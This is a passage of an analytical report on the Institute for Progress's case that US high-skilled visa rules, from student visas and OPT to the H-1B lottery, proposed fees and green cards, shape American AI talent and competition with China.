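# The Institute for Progress's case for high-skilled visa reform as AI policy

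## How do visa rules decide where a foreign AI researcher can work?

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank on innovation policy, co-founded by Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney. It argues that the United States should treat recruiting and retaining foreign AI researchers as part of its AI strategy, alongside the export controls that restrict sales of advanced AI chips abroad, especially to China. Jeremy Neufeld, who directs IFP's immigration work, presented its case to Congress in March 2026. IFP's page *High-Skilled Immigration* still lists Watney among its immigration researchers, but now gives his affiliation as Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

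Under American law, a foreign researcher who finishes a doctorate in machine learning can take only the jobs that a visa permits, while an American classmate can take any job. The visa depends on the type of employer, a lottery and, at the last step, the applicant's country of birth.

### From student visa to green card

Suppose the classmate comes from India. An American university admits her, and a consular officer grants her an F-1, the visa most international students in the United States use. Between 350,000 and 400,000 new students enter each year, according to Neufeld's *Keeping our Promises* (2026), his written testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Applicants have to satisfy the officer that they intend to go home after their studies, but in practice most recruiting of foreign talent happens through the F-1. Neufeld calls international education the front door for foreign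 talent and describes the later work visas mainly as tools for keeping people who are already in the country. New international enrollment fell 17 percent in the fall of 2025.

Her first job will probably depend on Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets F-1 graduates work for one year, or three if their degree is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). An official at her university recommends her, and then U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that rules on immigration applications, authorizes the work. The job must relate directly to her main field of study, according to DHS's *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026). But OPT has no lottery or annual cap, so for up to three years she can choose among universities, large companies and startups much as her American classmates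 do.

Neufeld puts the share of F-1 graduates who enter OPT at 54 percent, and most of the others go home without joining the American workforce. The share is 64 percent among STEM graduates and 67 percent among new PhDs, according to government data in *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP). DHS cites a much lower figure, about 20 percent, and infers that OPT cannot matter much to students. Both figures can be correct, because DHS divided one year's OPT participants by all enrolled international students, including those years from graduating, while IFP counted only graduates. IFP's denominator is better for measuring how many people use OPT to stay and work.

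To stay beyond OPT she will most likely need an H-1B, the main temporary work visa for graduates. The employer applies for it. For most employers the law caps new H-1Bs at 85,000 a year, 20,000 of them for holders of advanced degrees, and demand runs far above that. In the lottery for fiscal year 2026 employers made 343,981 registrations, by the count in the Institute for Progress' *Explaining the Proposed $103k H-1B Fee* (2026). USCIS had to select about 120,000 of them to fill the cap, because only some 71 percent of selections end in an approved petition. Each registration therefore had a chance of roughly 35 percent. Someone with three years of OPT can usually enter three annual draws, and at those odds would win at least one of them about 73 percent of the time, which explains much of the value of the STEM extension. (Since February 2026 USCIS has weighted the draw by wage level.)

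The share who actually move to an H-1B is lower. Neufeld reports that 52 percent of people on STEM OPT eventually do, as do about one in four of all international graduates. The difference presumably includes people who chose to leave, found another visa or had an employer who would not sponsor them.

An H-1B ties its holder to the employer that sponsored it, though another employer can file a petition to hire her. It also allows dual intent, so she can seek permanent residence without losing the temporary visa. Universities and nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the cap and can sponsor an H-1B at any time of year without a lottery. Because the exemption applies to the job, a postdoctoral researcher who leaves a university for a company then has to win the lottery.

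A researcher with a strong enough record can avoid the lottery with an O-1A, an uncapped temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability in science, business and some other fields. Because USCIS judges the record, the O-1A suits someone with prizes or widely cited papers better than a new graduate.

A green card, or permanent residence, permanently frees a researcher from needing a sponsor, so she can work for anyone or start a company. For many employment-based green cards, the employer must first obtain a labor certification, the Labor Department's finding that no suitable US worker is available. The government issues only about 120,000 employment-based green cards a year, in order of application. Fewer than half go to the workers themselves, because spouses and children count against the limit. Neufeld puts the backlog at more than a million approved petitions, which would take over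 eight years to clear at 120,000 a year even if nobody else applied. The law also limits the share that people born in any one country can receive, so applicants from India and China wait longest.

Neufeld's cautionary example is Erdal Arikan, a Turkish engineer trained at Caltech and MIT. Arikan could not get a green card and returned to Turkey, where he invented polar codes. Neufeld says China built its dominance in 5G on these codes, and that Arikan would be an American today under the rules in place when Katalin Karikó, a pioneer of mRNA vaccines, arrived in 1985. But Arikan faced the same system as Karikó. He finished his doctorate at MIT in 1985 and had joined a university in Ankara by 1987, and Congress did not set the present caps until 1990.

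### How the rules steer careers

If universities can offer a visa at any time and companies cannot, some foreign researchers will presumably stay in universities when they would rather work elsewhere. Catalina Amuedo-Dorantes and Delia Furtado tested this in a 2019 paper that Neufeld cites. Congress had temporarily raised the H-1B cap, and when it dropped back in fiscal year 2004, companies began to run out of visas while universities did not. Citizens of five countries, including Canada and Mexico, could use other work visas, so the cap barely affected them. The economists compared these students with other international students before and after the change, and found that the cap made international graduates more likely to take academic jobs. The comparison is a good one because a slump in technology hiring would have pushed both groups toward academia, and so would not explain a difference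 between them. Neufeld goes further and describes researchers as "trapped" in academic posts, but the paper shows only a shift in graduates' first choices and doesn't count the people who later wanted to leave and could not.

The imbalance is reversed at startups. Neufeld reports that 7 percent of foreign-born PhDs work in research and development at startups, against 16 percent of their US-born peers. His figures come from Michael Roach and John Skrentny, who surveyed doctoral students at leading American research universities and then followed them into their first jobs in industry. Because the survey began before graduation, they could compare the students' interest in startups, and they found that the foreign students were not less interested. That makes visas the most likely explanation, though the researchers could not vary the visa rules to prove it. OPT would have let most of these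 graduates join a startup temporarily. Keeping them after that is harder, because the startup has to pay immigration lawyers, risk losing the visa lottery and then sponsor a green card application that may take longer than the company survives.

The third finding is that each additional year of waiting for a green card lowers the share of new PhDs who stay in the country by more than five percentage points, according to a 2018 estimate by Pooja Khosla that Neufeld also cites. This finding calls for more caution than the first two, because the length of the wait depends heavily on country of birth, and graduates from the countries with the longest queues have had other reasons to go home. One example, which Neufeld himself describes, is China's Thousand Talents Plan, a state program that recruited mostly returnees. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that it separates the effect of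 the wait from the effect of these other reasons.

All of this research predates the current AI boom, and none of it is about AI researchers in particular. The mechanism should still apply to them, since they are subject to the same visa rules. The effects may differ in size, because a laboratory that competes hard for a few hundred people will spend more on sponsorship than the average employer of a STEM graduate.

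### The state of each step in December 2026

Since September 2025 the Trump administration has tried three ways to add a charge of about $100,000 to this path. The charges are easy to confuse, but they apply to different people.

| Charge | Who pays | Whom it affects | Whom it spares | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 H-1B payment | Employer | Workers hired from abroad, by universities as well as companies | People already in the country, mostly students | Two district courts have blocked it; an appeal is pending |
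| $103,265 H-1B fee | Employer | All 85,000 places under the cap, including graduates of US universities | Universities and other cap-exempt employers | Proposed; comments closed September 24, 2026 |
| OPT fees of $70,000, then $30,000 | University | International students who want to work in their field | Students who do not use OPT | Proposed October 2026 |

President Trump imposed the $100,000 H-1B payment by proclamation on September 19, 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, challenged it in Washington and lost that December. Twenty states challenged it in Massachusetts, where a district court struck it down on June 8, 2026. According to National Law Review, the court ruled that the payment was an unauthorized tax and that the agencies had introduced it without proper rulemaking. On July 24, the appeals court in Boston refused the administration's request to suspend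 that order, as Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. Trump nevertheless extended the payment for another year on September 18, through the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026). Twelve days later, a judge in California barred the agencies from enforcing the original or the extended payment until they complete public notice and comment. According to the Justice Action Center, which represents the plaintiffs in the California case, the payment is not in effect while the litigation continues.

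IFP's Neufeld told Congress that this payment had undermined recruitment from abroad by universities, research hospitals and national laboratories. Cap-exempt organizations hired 14,000 PhDs and 5,000 physicians from abroad between 2017 and 2022, and he thinks the payment would have blocked most of those hires. But he also said it had not harmed the main route, because students who change status inside the country do not owe it.

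The fee that DHS proposed next, in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, would reverse this pattern. It would exempt universities and apply to every petition under the cap, including those for students already in the country. A typical company's filing costs would rise from $3,595 to $106,860. Bo Cooper, an immigration lawyer quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), points out that the proposal "does not contemplate a refund" if USCIS denies the petition, and that a worker can move to another employer after the first one has paid. He expects the risk to affect the hiring of recent graduates most. The fee would thus widen the gap between academic and company jobs that Amuedo-Dorantes and Furtado found. A large AI company could pay the fee for a researcher it badly wanted, but a startup would find that much harder.

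DHS hopes to raise $8.8 billion a year toward the cost of the immigration system, and assumes that employers will still fill all 85,000 places. The Institute for Progress (IFP) doubts that they will. In its Q&A on the fee, IFP concedes that a higher fee could direct places to the workers employers value most, because demand is so far above the cap, but it objects to the amount. USCIS needed about 120,000 selections from 343,981 registrations, so demand could fall by 65 percent before any place went unused. IFP collects five estimates of how much demand would fall with a $100,000 fee. They range from 63 to 91 percent, and four are above 65 percent.

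The lowest estimate comes from the economist George Borjas, whose working paper DHS relies on. Borjas finds that H-1B workers earn 16 percent less than comparable Americans, a saving that an employer could put toward a fee. Economists who dispute his data find a gap of 5 percent, or even a premium of 6 percent, and employers in the same simulation drop out faster when they have less to save. The highest estimate is the observed 91 percent fall in petitions for workers abroad while the $100,000 payment was in force. The monthly drop grew from 81 percent at the start to more than 97 percent at the end. The 91 percent figure is a doubtful guide to the new fee, because employers could avoid the payment by hiring someone already in the country or by waiting for the courts. A fee on every capped petition would remove the first option. IFP also asked organizations that regularly sponsor H-1B workers,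 and their median answer was a cut of 77.5 percent, but they have an obvious interest in giving an alarming answer. A large fall in demand looks likely on this evidence, but it is less certain that places would go empty than IFP's tally suggests.

The first charge to affect a young researcher would be the one on OPT. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), published on October 8, would set a fee of $70,000 for each student's first OPT and $30,000 for any subsequent OPT. The university would have to pay before its official could enter the recommendation. A STEM graduate who used all three years would cost the university $100,000. In *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, written for the Chamber of Commerce, Shen (2026) notes that a graduate who had also done an internship under OPT before graduating could trigger a further charge. The fees were still a proposal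 when the Chamber filed that comment on November 6.

DHS wants the fees to combat fraud and protect American workers. It points to an investigation that found more than 10,000 OPT participants with "highly suspect employers", some of which listed home addresses as the workplace of hundreds of students. The Institute for Progress replies that these cases amount to about 3 percent of participants, that DHS has not established fraud in all of them, and that a rule against suspect employers would address them directly. This is a strong reply because a flat fee applies equally to a sham consultancy and a university's best doctoral student. But DHS also wants a smaller program, in which schools would recommend only "the most promising students", and the reply does not address that aim. DHS set the amount to match the H-1B charges so that nobody could use OPT to avoid them. The Chamber argues that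 a charge unrelated to the cost of running the program is a tax, which DHS has no authority to levy.

How far OPT would shrink is highly uncertain. IFP derives a fall of 23 to 99 percent from a recent economics paper, a range that runs from a setback to the near end of the program. In IFP's own survey, current and recent F-1 students were 40 to 80 percent less likely to try to stay if faced with a hypothetical fee. They may have overstated their reaction, but the decision would not be theirs alone, because the university would have to pay the fee. IFP uses such inputs to project a loss of about $362 billion in annual GDP after ten years. That figure is an average over scenarios and is subject to all of their uncertainty.

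Other rules along the path have also changed or may change. In March 2026 the Labor Department proposed to raise the minimum pay for entry-level H-1B jobs from about the 17th percentile of comparable local wages to the 34th, according to a Congressional Research Service report that IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026) summarizes. A court vacated a limit on how long students may stay, and the administration proposed to end the 60-day grace period. At the green card stage, the administration issued a policy in May on applying from abroad, and in October it suspended some companies from the program.

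## Why does IFP count immigration as AI policy?

IFP's answer is that the United States cannot lead in AI with only the researchers it produces at home. The argument has four premises:

1. Top AI researchers are scarce, and they come from all over the world.
2. The United States recruits them mainly through its universities.
3. American visa rules then turn some of them away.
4. Rival countries, above all China, gain the people whom the United States loses.

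If all four are true, visa rules help determine which country leads in AI. Neufeld (2024), in *The Immigration Advantage in the U.S.-China Strategic Contest for STEM Talent*, calls recruitment an "asymmetric advantage" because more people leave China than move there, so China cannot easily copy it. Without immigrants, he argues, the United States, with 4 percent of the world's population, would have to expand the STEM share of its workforce four times as fast as China does to keep up. There is strong evidence that leading researchers come from abroad, usually as students, but much weaker evidence that visa rules drive many of them to China.

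### Where the researchers come from

The clearest sign that AI researchers are scarce is their pay. In *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, Kraus (2025) points to packages worth more than $100 million for individual researchers.

The newest count of where AI researchers come from is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, from September 2026. It traces the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Researchers reported their own career histories on OpenReview, the platform for submitting papers, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). Ma and Yang treat the country of a first degree as the country of origin. By that measure, 57 percent of the researchers come from China and 13 percent from the United States,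 but 34 percent work in the United States. Since 89 percent of those with American first degrees stay, about two thirds of the elite researchers working in the country must have taken their first degree abroad. The foreign-born share is probably higher, because someone who moved to America for college counts as American.

Most of them seem to arrive as students. The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) cites federal survey data showing that foreign nationals earned more than half of American STEM doctorates, and most computer science doctorates, between 2015 and 2017. Brookings' *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership* reports that international students make up 70 percent of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields.

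IFP also relies heavily on figures about company founders. *Most of America's "Most Promising" AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined the birthplaces and education of the founders of the 50 American startups on Forbes's 2019 "AI 50" list. It estimated that 33 of the companies, or 66 percent, had at least one immigrant founder, and that 72 percent of the immigrant founders had first come on student visas. IFP's *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025) applies the same measure to the 2025 list and finds immigrant founders at 25 of 42 American companies, or 60 percent. The share is similar among highly valued startups across all industries. According to The American Bazaar's *Immigrants behind 59% of America's billion dollar companies* (2026), the National Foundation for American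 Policy's *Immigrants and US Billion Dollar Companies* (2026) found that immigrants had founded or co-founded 455 of 775 private US startups worth more than $1 billion, or 59 percent.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because a company counts if just one of its founders is an immigrant. The 50 startups of 2019 had 125 founders, an average of 2.5 each. If immigrants, who are about 16 percent of the population, founded companies only in proportion to their numbers, roughly a third of such startups would still have an immigrant founder. The immigrant share of founders is a better measure. CSET puts it at 53 of 125, or 42 percent, which is still far above 16 percent but well below the international share of graduate students in the field. That gap would fit the evidence that visas keep foreign PhDs out of startups.

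### What would one more visa add?

IFP's broadest claim is that immigrants are responsible for about a third of American innovation. Neufeld told Congress the share was 32 percent since 1976, and his 2024 essay put it at 36 percent for 1990 to 2016. Both figures come from a working paper by Shai Bernstein, Rebecca Diamond and three co-authors. They identified immigrant inventors by the age at which each person received a Social Security number, since people who grow up in the United States normally have one before they turn 20. Immigrants were 16 percent of inventors and directly produced 23 percent of innovation, measured by patents, citations and the patents' economic value.

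The rest of the total is the immigrants' effect on colleagues born in the United States. To estimate it, the economists tracked inventors whose co-inventors had died early. Their productivity fell, and it fell further when the colleague who died was an immigrant. Early deaths make a good test because they are usually unrelated to how well the research was going. But they also break up teams that already work, and that damage may be larger than the benefit a newcomer would bring. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, since many of the field's most important ideas appear in papers.

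None of these shares measures what an additional visa adds. If the government admitted another thousand engineers, some might be less able than the immigrants already in the country, and some might take jobs that Americans would have done equally well. Others would have come on a different visa or worked for the same company from abroad. A startup with one immigrant founder might have existed without that founder. The gain from the extra visas could therefore be much smaller than the immigrant share of founders or patents suggests.

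The effect of admitting more workers need not be small, however. Until 2026 the government chose H-1B workers at random, so the people it turned down, who would have filled any extra places, were on average as able as those it accepted. Most H-1B workers are not leading AI researchers, so this is weak evidence about AI in particular. But the lottery lets economists compare winners with losers, which is a far better test of immigration's effects than counting immigrant founders.

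### Do visa rules drive researchers away?

Most international students who earn STEM PhDs in the United States stay. The Institute for Progress reports that 87 percent of those who finished a computer science doctorate in 2017 intended to remain, and that at least 65 percent of every class of international STEM PhDs since 2000 has done so. Among AI PhDs who had left, one third told a CSET survey that immigration constraints were highly relevant to their decision. This is direct evidence that the rules drive some researchers away, although most of those who left did not give visas that much weight. Graduates with master's degrees leave far more often, according to Neufeld, who cites an estimate that the country loses 68 percent of its international STEM graduates each year. The rules may therefore do the least damage to the retention of PhDs, the graduates IFP most wants to keep.

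The size of the effect is uncertain even for PhDs. Neufeld's essay cites Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie, who found that each year of green card delay lowers the share of Chinese graduates who stay by just over two percentage points. That is less than half Khosla's estimate for new PhDs in general.

For AI researchers, the best evidence is *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). Sheehan and Zhuang took 100 researchers who had studied in China, worked at American institutions and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019, and looked up where they were six years later. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions and ten had gone to China. That is a high retention rate after a period of visa delays, collapsed espionage cases and closed borders. However, the sample leaves out anyone who arrived after 2019, and the ten who returned were unusually influential.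 One was Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and later founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang do not attribute his departure to a visa problem.

The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, according to a Stanford report covered by Fortune (2026), though arrivals still exceed departures. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors who work in China rose from 57 to 69 percent. The Carnegie Endowment says the likely reasons are the boom in Chinese AI jobs and tighter American visa rules, but its data cannot separate their effects.

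More of these authors now work in China than in the United States. In 2022, 46 percent worked in the United States and 27 percent in China; by 2025, 34 percent worked in the United States and 41 percent in China. Over the same period, the share of all authors who had trained in China but worked elsewhere fell only from about 20 percent to about 18 percent. China moved ahead mostly by training many more researchers and employing them at home, so American visa rules can have played only a limited part.

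Other counts differ on which country leads. The Stanford report still describes the United States as home to the most AI researchers and developers "by far", while City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a count by the company Digital Science that puts China ahead of the United States, Britain and Europe combined. The ranking depends on how AI researchers are defined. A count of conference authors also misses people whose employers keep their work secret, a gap that is probably largest at the leading American companies.

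### Who gains the people America loses?

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised American observers in early 2025, is the usual example of a rival's gain. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published a study of the 356 researchers credited on its seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers were known, 53.5 percent had never worked or studied at an institution outside China. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China, which the study presents as an American failure of retention. But a sample of DeepSeek researchers is bound to consist largely of people who work in China, so it cannot show what share of American-trained researchers return there. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and followed them over time, which is the right way to measure retention. The Hoover study is more useful for its other finding, that China can now train top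 researchers who never work or study in the United States.

China is also trying to recruit foreigners. Qiming, the successor to the Thousand Talents Plan, offers overseas experts a living subsidy of 500,000 to one million yuan. China has introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers, and its five-year plan of March 2026 promises an immigration system for high-tech talent. So far few foreigners have come, and China mainly gains its own graduates. In 2025 the United States had 30 Chinese-trained researchers for every American-trained researcher in China, a ratio repeated in The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). By Carnegie's figures, only about one in 25 of the elite researchers working in China did their first degree outside the country.

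Canada has had more success recruiting foreigners. It once opened 10,000 places aimed at workers stuck in the American green card queue, and Neufeld reports that it received 10,000 applications within 24 hours. American employers lose when a researcher moves to Toronto, but China does not gain, so Canada's recruiting is a good economic argument for reform but a weaker strategic one.

Neufeld uses the story of Erdal Arikan and 5G as an example of the United States turning away a scientist and enriching a rival. But Arikan left before the present caps existed, and other details do not fit either. In the 2024 essay, Neufeld says that Arikan could not get a visa, that Huawei "recruited" him, and that his work contributed to a breakthrough in AI. The 2026 testimony, which refers to a green card instead and omits the claims about recruitment and AI, is closer to the record. Arikan taught at the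 University of Illinois before he went home, according to the IEEE Information Theory Society's *Erdal Arıkan Awarded the IEEE Richard W. Hamming Medal* (2017), and Huawei (2018) still called him a Turkish professor when it gave him an award.

Huawei benefited from a paper that anyone could read. Clarke's *Huawei honours Turkish professor for 5G polar codes* dates the paper to 2008, about two decades after Arikan went home, and says that Huawei saw its potential in 2010. Americans could use the idea too. Engineers at UC San Diego patented their own polar-code technology, which the university licensed to Samsung. 5G uses polar codes only for control signals and a different family of codes for data, according to Wikipedia's *Polar code (coding theory)*. A green card might have kept Arikan in America, but nobody knows whether he would have had the same idea there or whether an American company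 would have backed it as Huawei did.

### Talent and chips

Export controls deny China chips, and they work as long as China cannot make them, smuggle them or do without them. A visa adds a researcher to the United States. It takes one away from China only if that person would otherwise have worked there, which is unlikely for most Indian or French researchers. Recruiting from China can do both, and IFP has suggested that the Defense Department identify people at Chinese AI laboratories worth poaching.

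IFP recommends both immigration reform and export controls as AI policy, but it makes stronger claims for export controls. In March 2025 the Institute for Progress answered the government's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Talent and export controls each get one of the submission's six headings, but talent accounts for one of the twelve recommendations, a bundle of a dozen measures, and export controls for three. IFP attributes the "largest moat" between American and Chinese AI to chip access, and calls export controls "the main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to Chinese parity. It makes a more modest claim for immigration, that the country relies heavily on foreign-born talent and could lose its edge without reform. Neufeld's strong phrase "asymmetric advantage" compares America with China rather than immigration with chips.

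DeepSeek's example can support either export controls or high-skilled visa reform. IFP quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Kraus stresses how much the company achieved with relatively modest computing power and credits its researchers. Both can be right. If good researchers can do more with fewer chips, export controls will do less to delay a country that has many good researchers, and this is the best reason to consider the two policies together. Johnston and Zegart, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, reach a similar conclusion, that American policy has concentrated on computing power and export controls and must now compete for people. But more than half of DeepSeek's researchers never left China, so easier American visas would have had to attract them to the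 United States, not just help them stay.

Export controls and immigration policy can also conflict. Under "deemed export" rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it. IFP says uncertainty about these rules discourages immigrant inventors from founding companies in sensitive fields, and it wants clearer guidance.

### The White House response

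The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, contains no visa reforms for AI researchers. At an event that month, someone asked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, how the administration meant to recruit the world's best AI talent. Kraus reports that Kratsios talked mostly about electricians, air-conditioning technicians and the plan's apprenticeships for such trades. Near the end, he said that attracting top scientists was valuable, but he proposed no changes to immigration rules.

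David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said in the winter of 2024–25 that "no one on the AI team will be working on immigration policy". That December, he also tried to calm Laura Loomer, a pro-Trump activist who objected to possible green card reforms, by telling her that the government should seal the border before even discussing legal immigration. Kraus replies that worries about the border and crime have little to do with AI researchers, and that 71 percent of Trump's supporters in a 2024 Pew Research Center survey favored admitting more high-skilled immigrants. He finds that the administration's measures have conflicting effects on AI talent, and takes this as a sign that AI talent was not a main consideration in any of them.

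## What would IFP change in the O-1, the H-1B and green cards?

IFP wants the government to make the O-1A easier to use, award H-1B visas by pay, and add green cards for people whom employers or the government value highly. Federal agencies could change the O-1A on their own, and they have repeatedly rewritten the H-1B lottery by regulation. Only Congress can raise the number of green cards.

### The O-1A

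The O-1A has no cap, yet the government issues only about 10,000 a year. One obstacle is the consular interview. The State Department's manual and DHS's regulations give the visa what IFP calls "quasi-dual intent", and consular officers have turned away startup founders who could not prove that they planned to leave the United States. IFP wants both agencies to grant full dual intent, which H-1B holders already have. IFP gives no count of these refusals, so the benefit is hard to estimate.

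IFP would also let the spouses of O-1A holders work. Their O-3 visas don't allow this, whereas many H-1B workers' spouses have been able to work since 2015. DHS could make this change by regulation. A third proposal would let researchers renew their visas without a trip abroad, which can interrupt their work for months. The State Department renewed most such visas inside the United States until 2004, and a pilot program that revived the practice ended in April 2024.

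None of this would change who qualifies or give USCIS a more objective standard for judging AI workers. Neufeld (2025) points out in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy* that many founders can qualify only after their company has succeeded, so they need another visa to start it.

### Awarding the H-1B by pay

Under compensation ranking, USCIS would rank applicants by the pay their employers offer, regardless of occupation, and fill the 85,000 places from the top of the list. Neufeld would first adjust pay for local prices and for age, since a 25-year-old has more working years ahead than a 50-year-old. He reasons that in a competitive market employers pay workers roughly what they contribute. An auction would select nearly the same people, but the government would collect more of the gain.

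IFP's main estimate of the benefit of ranking H-1B applicants by compensation comes from *Talent Recruitment Roulette* (2025). Neufeld obtained USCIS records of about 513,000 approved petitions for fiscal years 2018 to 2023 and used them to simulate the applicant pool 20,000 times. New H-1B workers earned an average of $97,000 under the random lottery and $137,000, or 41 percent more, under compensation ranking.

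He then converted pay into GDP. The model assumes that 85,000 workers enter each year, that 10 percent of each cohort leaves annually, and that pay rises 3 percent a year for those who stay. It divides their total pay by 0.58, labor's projected share of national income, and adds smaller amounts for working spouses and for the recruiting costs that a lottery wastes. Over ten years, workers chosen by random lottery add about $1.3 trillion to GDP. Ranking applicants by compensation adds another $1.1 trillion, or 88 percent more, with the same number of visas.

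The 41 percent rise in pay from ranking applicants becomes an 88 percent rise in value mainly because the model extends each system's pay growth rate to 2033. Between 2018 and 2023, pay rose by 23 percent among lottery winners and by 41 percent among the 85,000 best-paid applicants, so the projected gap keeps widening. If the ranked workers' pay stayed 41 percent above the lottery winners', the gain would be about half as large. Six years of data are weak evidence that the trend will last another decade.

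Neufeld calls the estimate conservative because it leaves out the effect of better selection on innovation. But the model counts everything an H-1B worker produces as new output, as if no American would have done any of the work. Much of the gain also goes to the immigrants themselves. The model holds the applicant pool fixed, although some employers would raise their offers and others would apply for the first time. The comparison is also out of date, because DHS had already replaced the random lottery when Neufeld repeated the 88 percent figure to Congress in March 2026.

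### The weighted lottery

The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) took effect on February 27, 2026. An applicant now gets one entry in the H-1B lottery at wage level I, two at level II, three at level III and four at level IV. The level is the highest one whose threshold the offered salary reaches. The thresholds are roughly the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles of pay for the same occupation in the same area.

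Suppose a company in an expensive city offers a junior AI scientist $160,000, just short of level II for research scientists there. Another company offers an experienced IT worker $100,000, which reaches level III for that occupation. The salaries are invented, but the lottery odds are DHS's estimates, taken from a comparison by TRAC, a research center that analyzes government data. For compensation ranking, the table uses a cutoff of $130,000, the lowest successful salary in IFP's simulation for fiscal year 2024.

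| System | AI scientist, $160,000, level I | IT worker, $100,000, level III |
|---|---|---|
| Random lottery | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| Weighted lottery | 15.3% | 45.9% |
| Compensation ranking | Selected | Not selected |

If the scientist entered three annual draws while on OPT, her chance of winning at least once would fall from 65 percent under the random lottery to 39 percent under the weighted one. A small raise that took her to level II would double her chance in any one year, but if she were already at level IV, even a large raise would not improve it.

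Neufeld objects that wage levels measure seniority within an occupation and so favor the wrong people. On the day DHS proposed the rule, he published the Institute for Progress's *The "Wage Level" Mirage* (2025), which simulates the weighted lottery and a ranking by compensation on data for fiscal years 2021 to 2024. The weighted lottery raised the median salary by only 3 percent, from $92,000 to $95,000, while the ranking raised it to $140,000. Large outsourcing companies, which mostly register mid-career staff at levels II and III, received 8 percent more visas under the weighted lottery and over 60 percent fewer under the ranking. F-1 graduates received 7 percent fewer under the weighted lottery and 7 percent more under the ranking. The number of PhDs rose by 22 percent under the weighted lottery and 148 percent under the ranking.

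The Economic Innovation Group, another Washington think tank, reached a similar view. According to its *Comment Letter to DHS re H1B Weighted Lottery Proposal* (2025), wage levels explain only 25 percent of the variation in H-1B salaries. International students are more likely than other applicants to be at wage level I, yet their median salary is higher because they cluster in well-paid fields.

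However, IFP's simulation probably overstates the problem. It took each worker's level from the form on which the employer certifies the job's level, but the rule assigns entries by salary. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Effects of the New (March 2026) H-1B Visa Lottery* (2026) explains that an applicant can therefore receive more entries than the job's classification would suggest. One of IFP's examples is a PhD at OpenAI who earns $280,000 in a job certified at level II. She would be limited to two entries only if her salary were below the level III threshold for her occupation and area, and it may well be above it.

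In Neufeld's earlier paper, which inferred wage levels from pay, a strict ranking by level raised average pay by 31 percent and cut visas for companies that depend heavily on H-1B workers by 41 percent. A weighted lottery would have a weaker effect than a strict ranking, but the different way of assigning levels may explain some of the contrast with the 3 percent. The basic objection still applies, because the rule compares AI scientists only with other scientists and IT workers only with other IT workers.

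The first weighted H-1B lottery did not obviously hurt graduates of American universities. SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H1B Visa Cap* reports that 71.5 percent of the people selected had advanced degrees from American universities, up from 57 percent a year earlier, and that only 17.7 percent of selected registrations were at the lowest wage level. But registrations also fell by 38.5 percent, to 211,600. The $100,000 payment for workers hired from abroad probably kept many of the graduates' competitors out of the lottery, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the weighting. USCIS has not released the selection rate, according to the National Law Review, but if it again needed about 120,000 selections, the average chance of selection was above one half, far better than DHS had forecast.

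Employers can also game wage levels more easily than pay. An outsourcing company might register a software developer as a computer programmer, an occupation with lower typical pay, and reach a higher wage level with the same salary. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *How Strategic Reclassification Can Undercut the New H-1B Lottery Design* (2026) estimates that 61 percent of registrations could gain a level by moving to a closely related occupation. If employers did this, they would undo 42 percent of the expected rise in pay. DHS says it can deter this, but it does not examine registrations before the lottery, so it could catch a misclassified job only when it reviews the petition.

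### Why DHS rejected compensation ranking

DHS considered ranking by salary but decided against it, saying this would unfairly favor certain professions, industries and places, such as computer and engineering jobs in expensive cities. It also wanted employers at every wage level to have some chance of selection. It found adjustments for age and the cost of living too complicated, and declined to give extra weight to AI, startups or nonprofits.

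The complaint about expensive cities is the easiest to answer, because adjusting pay for regional prices in IFP's simulation reduced the annual gain of $114 billion by only about $0.7 billion. The complaint about occupations comes from a disagreement over what the H-1B is for. IFP wants it to favor high-paying fields, while DHS wants it to stay open to all fields.

Two other think tanks agree with IFP on the main point. The Heritage Foundation's *Rethinking the H-1B Visa Program* also recommends ranking applications by salary, and the Economic Innovation Group's *There’s a better way to allocate H-1B visas* would rank people by expected lifetime earnings. *Practical H-1B Reforms to Serve U.S. Economic Interests*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), would instead prioritize strategic sectors such as AI and protect entry-level workers and small firms.

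It is still unsettled whether DHS could adopt a strict ranking without Congress. The first Trump administration issued a rule that ranked applicants by wage level, but a court struck it down because the acting secretary who approved it did not hold office lawfully. The court did not decide whether DHS had the power to replace the lottery.

### A different way to set wage levels

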